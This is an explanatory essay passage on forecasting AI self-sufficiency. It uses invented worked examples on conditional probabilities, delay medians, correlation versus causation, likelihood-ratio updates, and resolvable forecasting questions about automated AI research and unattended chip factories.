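A single probability for the whole stack is hard to argue about because nobody can see which assumptions produced it. It helps to build the number in steps. The forecaster first writes down exactly what has to happen and who will decide whether it has, then estimates the probability that research reaches its threshold. The forecaster then estimates the probability that production reaches its threshold, both if research does and if it doesn't.

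In an invented example, a forecaster gives research parity a 60% chance by the end of 2030. If it arrives by then, production has a 50% chance of reaching adequacy by the end of 2036. If it doesn't, the chance is 15%. The total is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36, or 36%.

Raising the 50% to 80% brings the total to 54%. Raising the chance of research parity from 60% to 80% brings the total only to 43%, and even certainty about research parity would bring it only to 50%. Two people who agree about AI research can therefore still disagree widely about production.

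Cotra and Lee may be such a pair. In their conversation, Cotra recalled Lee writing that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but that it would lack enough bodies to operate. Suppose both gave research parity 60% and the 15% also applied to self-sufficiency. Cotra's forecast of better than even odds within ten years would then require a link of at least 73%, rather than 50%. Lee's forecast of under 10% would require a link below about 7%, although it covers twice as much time. That link is lower than the 15%, and research parity would hardly make self-sufficiency less likely, so Lee would presumably lower the 15% too. Even if he lowered it to zero, his link would have to be below 17%. Neither has stated these figures, but the gap shows how much of their disagreement could be about the step from research to production.

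Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the two camps start from different periods of history. Sceptics point to the past 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew about 2% a year and neither electricity nor computers visibly raised the rate. They expect any smooth story about AI to leave out obstacles, as such stories have before. The other camp looks back thousands of years, to when growth was perhaps 0.1% a year, and concludes that growth can exceed 2%. Its members examine each proposed bottleneck and conclude that it would slow an explosion without preventing one. In the example, the two camps would disagree about how much the forecaster should subtract from the 50% for obstacles nobody has listed.

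### Adding the delays

The 50% should come from an estimate of how long the physical work would take. An arrival "by the end of 2030" could be early or late, which affects how much time is left for that work. Suppose a third of the 60% probability falls before the end of 2028, leaving at least eight years for production, and the rest falls in 2029 and 2030, leaving six to eight years. If production has a 60% chance of meeting the deadline in the first case and a 45% chance in the second, the weighted average is 50%.

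To estimate the chance for the later arrivals, the forecaster could list the delays. For example, AI might need one year to learn the work of a chip factory, making enough robots might take two more, building new plants three, and getting the plants to run one. Done in sequence, these steps would take seven years, so if parity came at the end of 2030, production would miss the deadline by a year. If companies made the robots while building the plants, the total would be five years and production would reach the threshold a year early. The estimate then needs a spread, because any step could take much longer than planned.

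Adding median delays can give the wrong median for the total. Suppose automating research takes two years with a probability of 60% and ten years with a probability of 40%, and automating production then takes a further two or ten years with the same probabilities, independently. Each delay has a median of two years, but the chance that both take two years is only 36%, so the median total is 12 years rather than four. The median date for production is therefore ten years after the median date for research, even though the wait between them has a 60% chance of being two years.

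Greenblatt's forecasts show the same effect. His median for AI that beats top experts at all remote work is about three and a half years after his median for research parity. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects only about 1.75 years between the two milestones. Cotra's two medians, early 2030 and mid-2032, are about two and a half years apart, but she doesn't necessarily expect a wait of that length.

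### Whether research causes the change in production

Even a well-calibrated pair of probabilities may not show that automated research speeds up production. The example assigns production a probability of 50% with research parity and 15% without it, but part of that gap could come from something that helps both, such as a large increase in investment.

In an extreme version, all of it could. Suppose research has no effect on production, and an investment boom has a 50% chance. In a boom, research parity by 2030 has a 90% chance and production adequacy by 2036 has a 64% chance. Without a boom, the chances are 30% and 8%. Three-quarters of the cases with research parity have a boom, so production succeeds in 0.75 × 64% + 0.25 × 8% = 50% of them. Only one in eight of the cases without research parity has a boom, and production succeeds in 15% of those. Both results match the first example,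 even though research has no effect on production here.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this gap between conditional and causal questions as a known flaw in forecasting. It also reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement. Until someone has measured that improvement, an AI's good record on ordinary questions is a poor reason to trust its estimate of the link.

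### Changing the number when evidence arrives

A likelihood ratio shows how far a piece of evidence should move a forecast. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the forecast event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't happen.

Suppose that by 2030 a chip factory has run for a month with nobody inside and nobody controlling the machines remotely. The forecaster thinks this had a 30% chance of happening if production was going to reach adequacy by 2036 and a 10% chance if it wasn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The original forecast of 36% is equivalent to odds of 36 to 64, or 9 to 16. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 27 to 16, or a probability of about 63%.

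If 2030 ends without such a run, the ratio is 70% to 90%, or 7/9, which lowers the odds to 7 to 16 and the forecast to about 30%. This moves the forecast less than a successful run would, because most factories would not have managed the run by 2030 in either case. The forecaster should write down the 30% and 10% chances of a run in advance, since almost any event can look like strong evidence afterwards.

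Company announcements usually have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose an AI company would publish an impressive automation figure in 80% of the futures where research reaches parity by 2030, and in 70% of the futures where it doesn't. The ratio is 1.14, which raises the forecast for research parity from 60% to about 63%. A figure that the company would have had to publish even if it was embarrassing could change the forecast much more.

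When reports are related, a forecaster can count the same evidence twice. Starting from 36%, three independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise the forecast to 82%. If all three describe the effects of one new model, they are closer to a single report, which would raise the forecast to only 53%. Staff surveys, usage figures and benchmark scores often rise together after a release, so treating them as independent can raise the forecast too much.

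### Where a forecast can mislead

AI research can cross an automation threshold without anyone noticing. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects a period when people still do scattered tasks throughout the stack and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. A forecast of when research crosses a threshold should therefore differ from a forecast of when someone demonstrates it. If there is a 70% chance that research reaches adequacy by 2028, and in 30% of those cases someone also demonstrates it by then, a question that requires the demonstration has a 21% chance of resolving as yes.

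Another mistake is to treat the stages as independent. Suppose production adequacy by 2036 needs good robots, automated knowledge of chipmaking and self-running power plants, each with a 60% chance. Multiplying these gives 22%. But better AI would help with all three, so success in one makes success in the others more likely. If the three always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 60%. The right estimate is probably between 22% and 60%, so multiplying gives a number that is too low and misleadingly precise.

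A median can also leave out the chance that the event never happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees on AGI before 2100, which has an 80% chance. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the unconditional median is later. Lee's figure of fifty years is ambiguous in a similar way. He gives self-sufficient AI a 50% chance within fifty years if the figure already accounts for the 15% chance that it never arrives, but about 43% if the figure assumes that it eventually does.

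Forecasts may also leave out political decisions. Greenblatt says his mostly ignore aggressive government action to slow AI down, though they include ordinary regulation. Someone who gave such action a 20% chance, and thought it would rule out research parity by the end of 2028, would lower his 30% forecast to 24%. A forecast that left out pauses by the companies would need a similar adjustment.

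Companies also control most of the data needed to resolve forecasting questions about research. They can change a measure, redact unfavorable details or stop publishing. If a question resolves on "credible reports" that a company has automated its research, forecasters have to predict what the company will publicize as well as what its technology will be able to do.

### Questions that someone could resolve

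The following invented questions fix a test, a date and a judge. They use the closed projects and unattended factory runs described earlier.

- *By 31 December 2030, will AI agents working alone make more progress than people working alone at a leading AI company?* A company counts as leading if one of its models is among the five highest on the ECI when the test begins. An outside evaluator chooses ten research projects and a measure of progress for each. The agents and a team of the company's own researchers get the same chips and one month per project, and the researchers may use no AI newer than 2020. The compute that runs the agents counts towards their share. The answer is yes if the agents make more progress on at least six projects and the evaluator publishes the results. If no leading company allows a test, the question is void.

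- *By 31 December 2036, will a factory have made advanced AI chips for 180 days without human labour?* Nobody may enter the site or control its machines remotely, and no person may unload deliveries. At least half of the chips must come from wafers started after day 90, so that the factory cannot pass by finishing old work. Independent engineers check the door and network records and test a sample of the chips. If nobody has attempted such a run, the answer is no.

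The rules for a missing test deliberately differ between the two questions. A company might refuse the first test to protect its secrets, and treating the refusal as a no would confuse secrecy with lack of ability. But companies with weak agents may be the ones that refuse, so the tests that do take place could overstate what agents can generally do. For the second question, forecasters have to include the chance that no manufacturer tries.

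A yes to the second question would not show adequacy for the whole stack, because people could still be making the factory's chemicals, spare parts and electricity. A forecaster could ask the same question about a power station, a wafer supplier and a maker of lithography machines. The whole stack is less likely to pass than its least likely part, unless the other parts would all pass whenever that part did.

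To measure the link, the organiser would ask the factory question twice, once assuming the research question resolves as yes and once assuming it resolves as no. When the research question resolves, the organiser would cancel the version whose condition failed, or both versions if the research question is void. Asking for separate forecasts under high and low investment in AI chips would help show how much of the gap between the two versions forecasters attribute to automated research and how much to investment.
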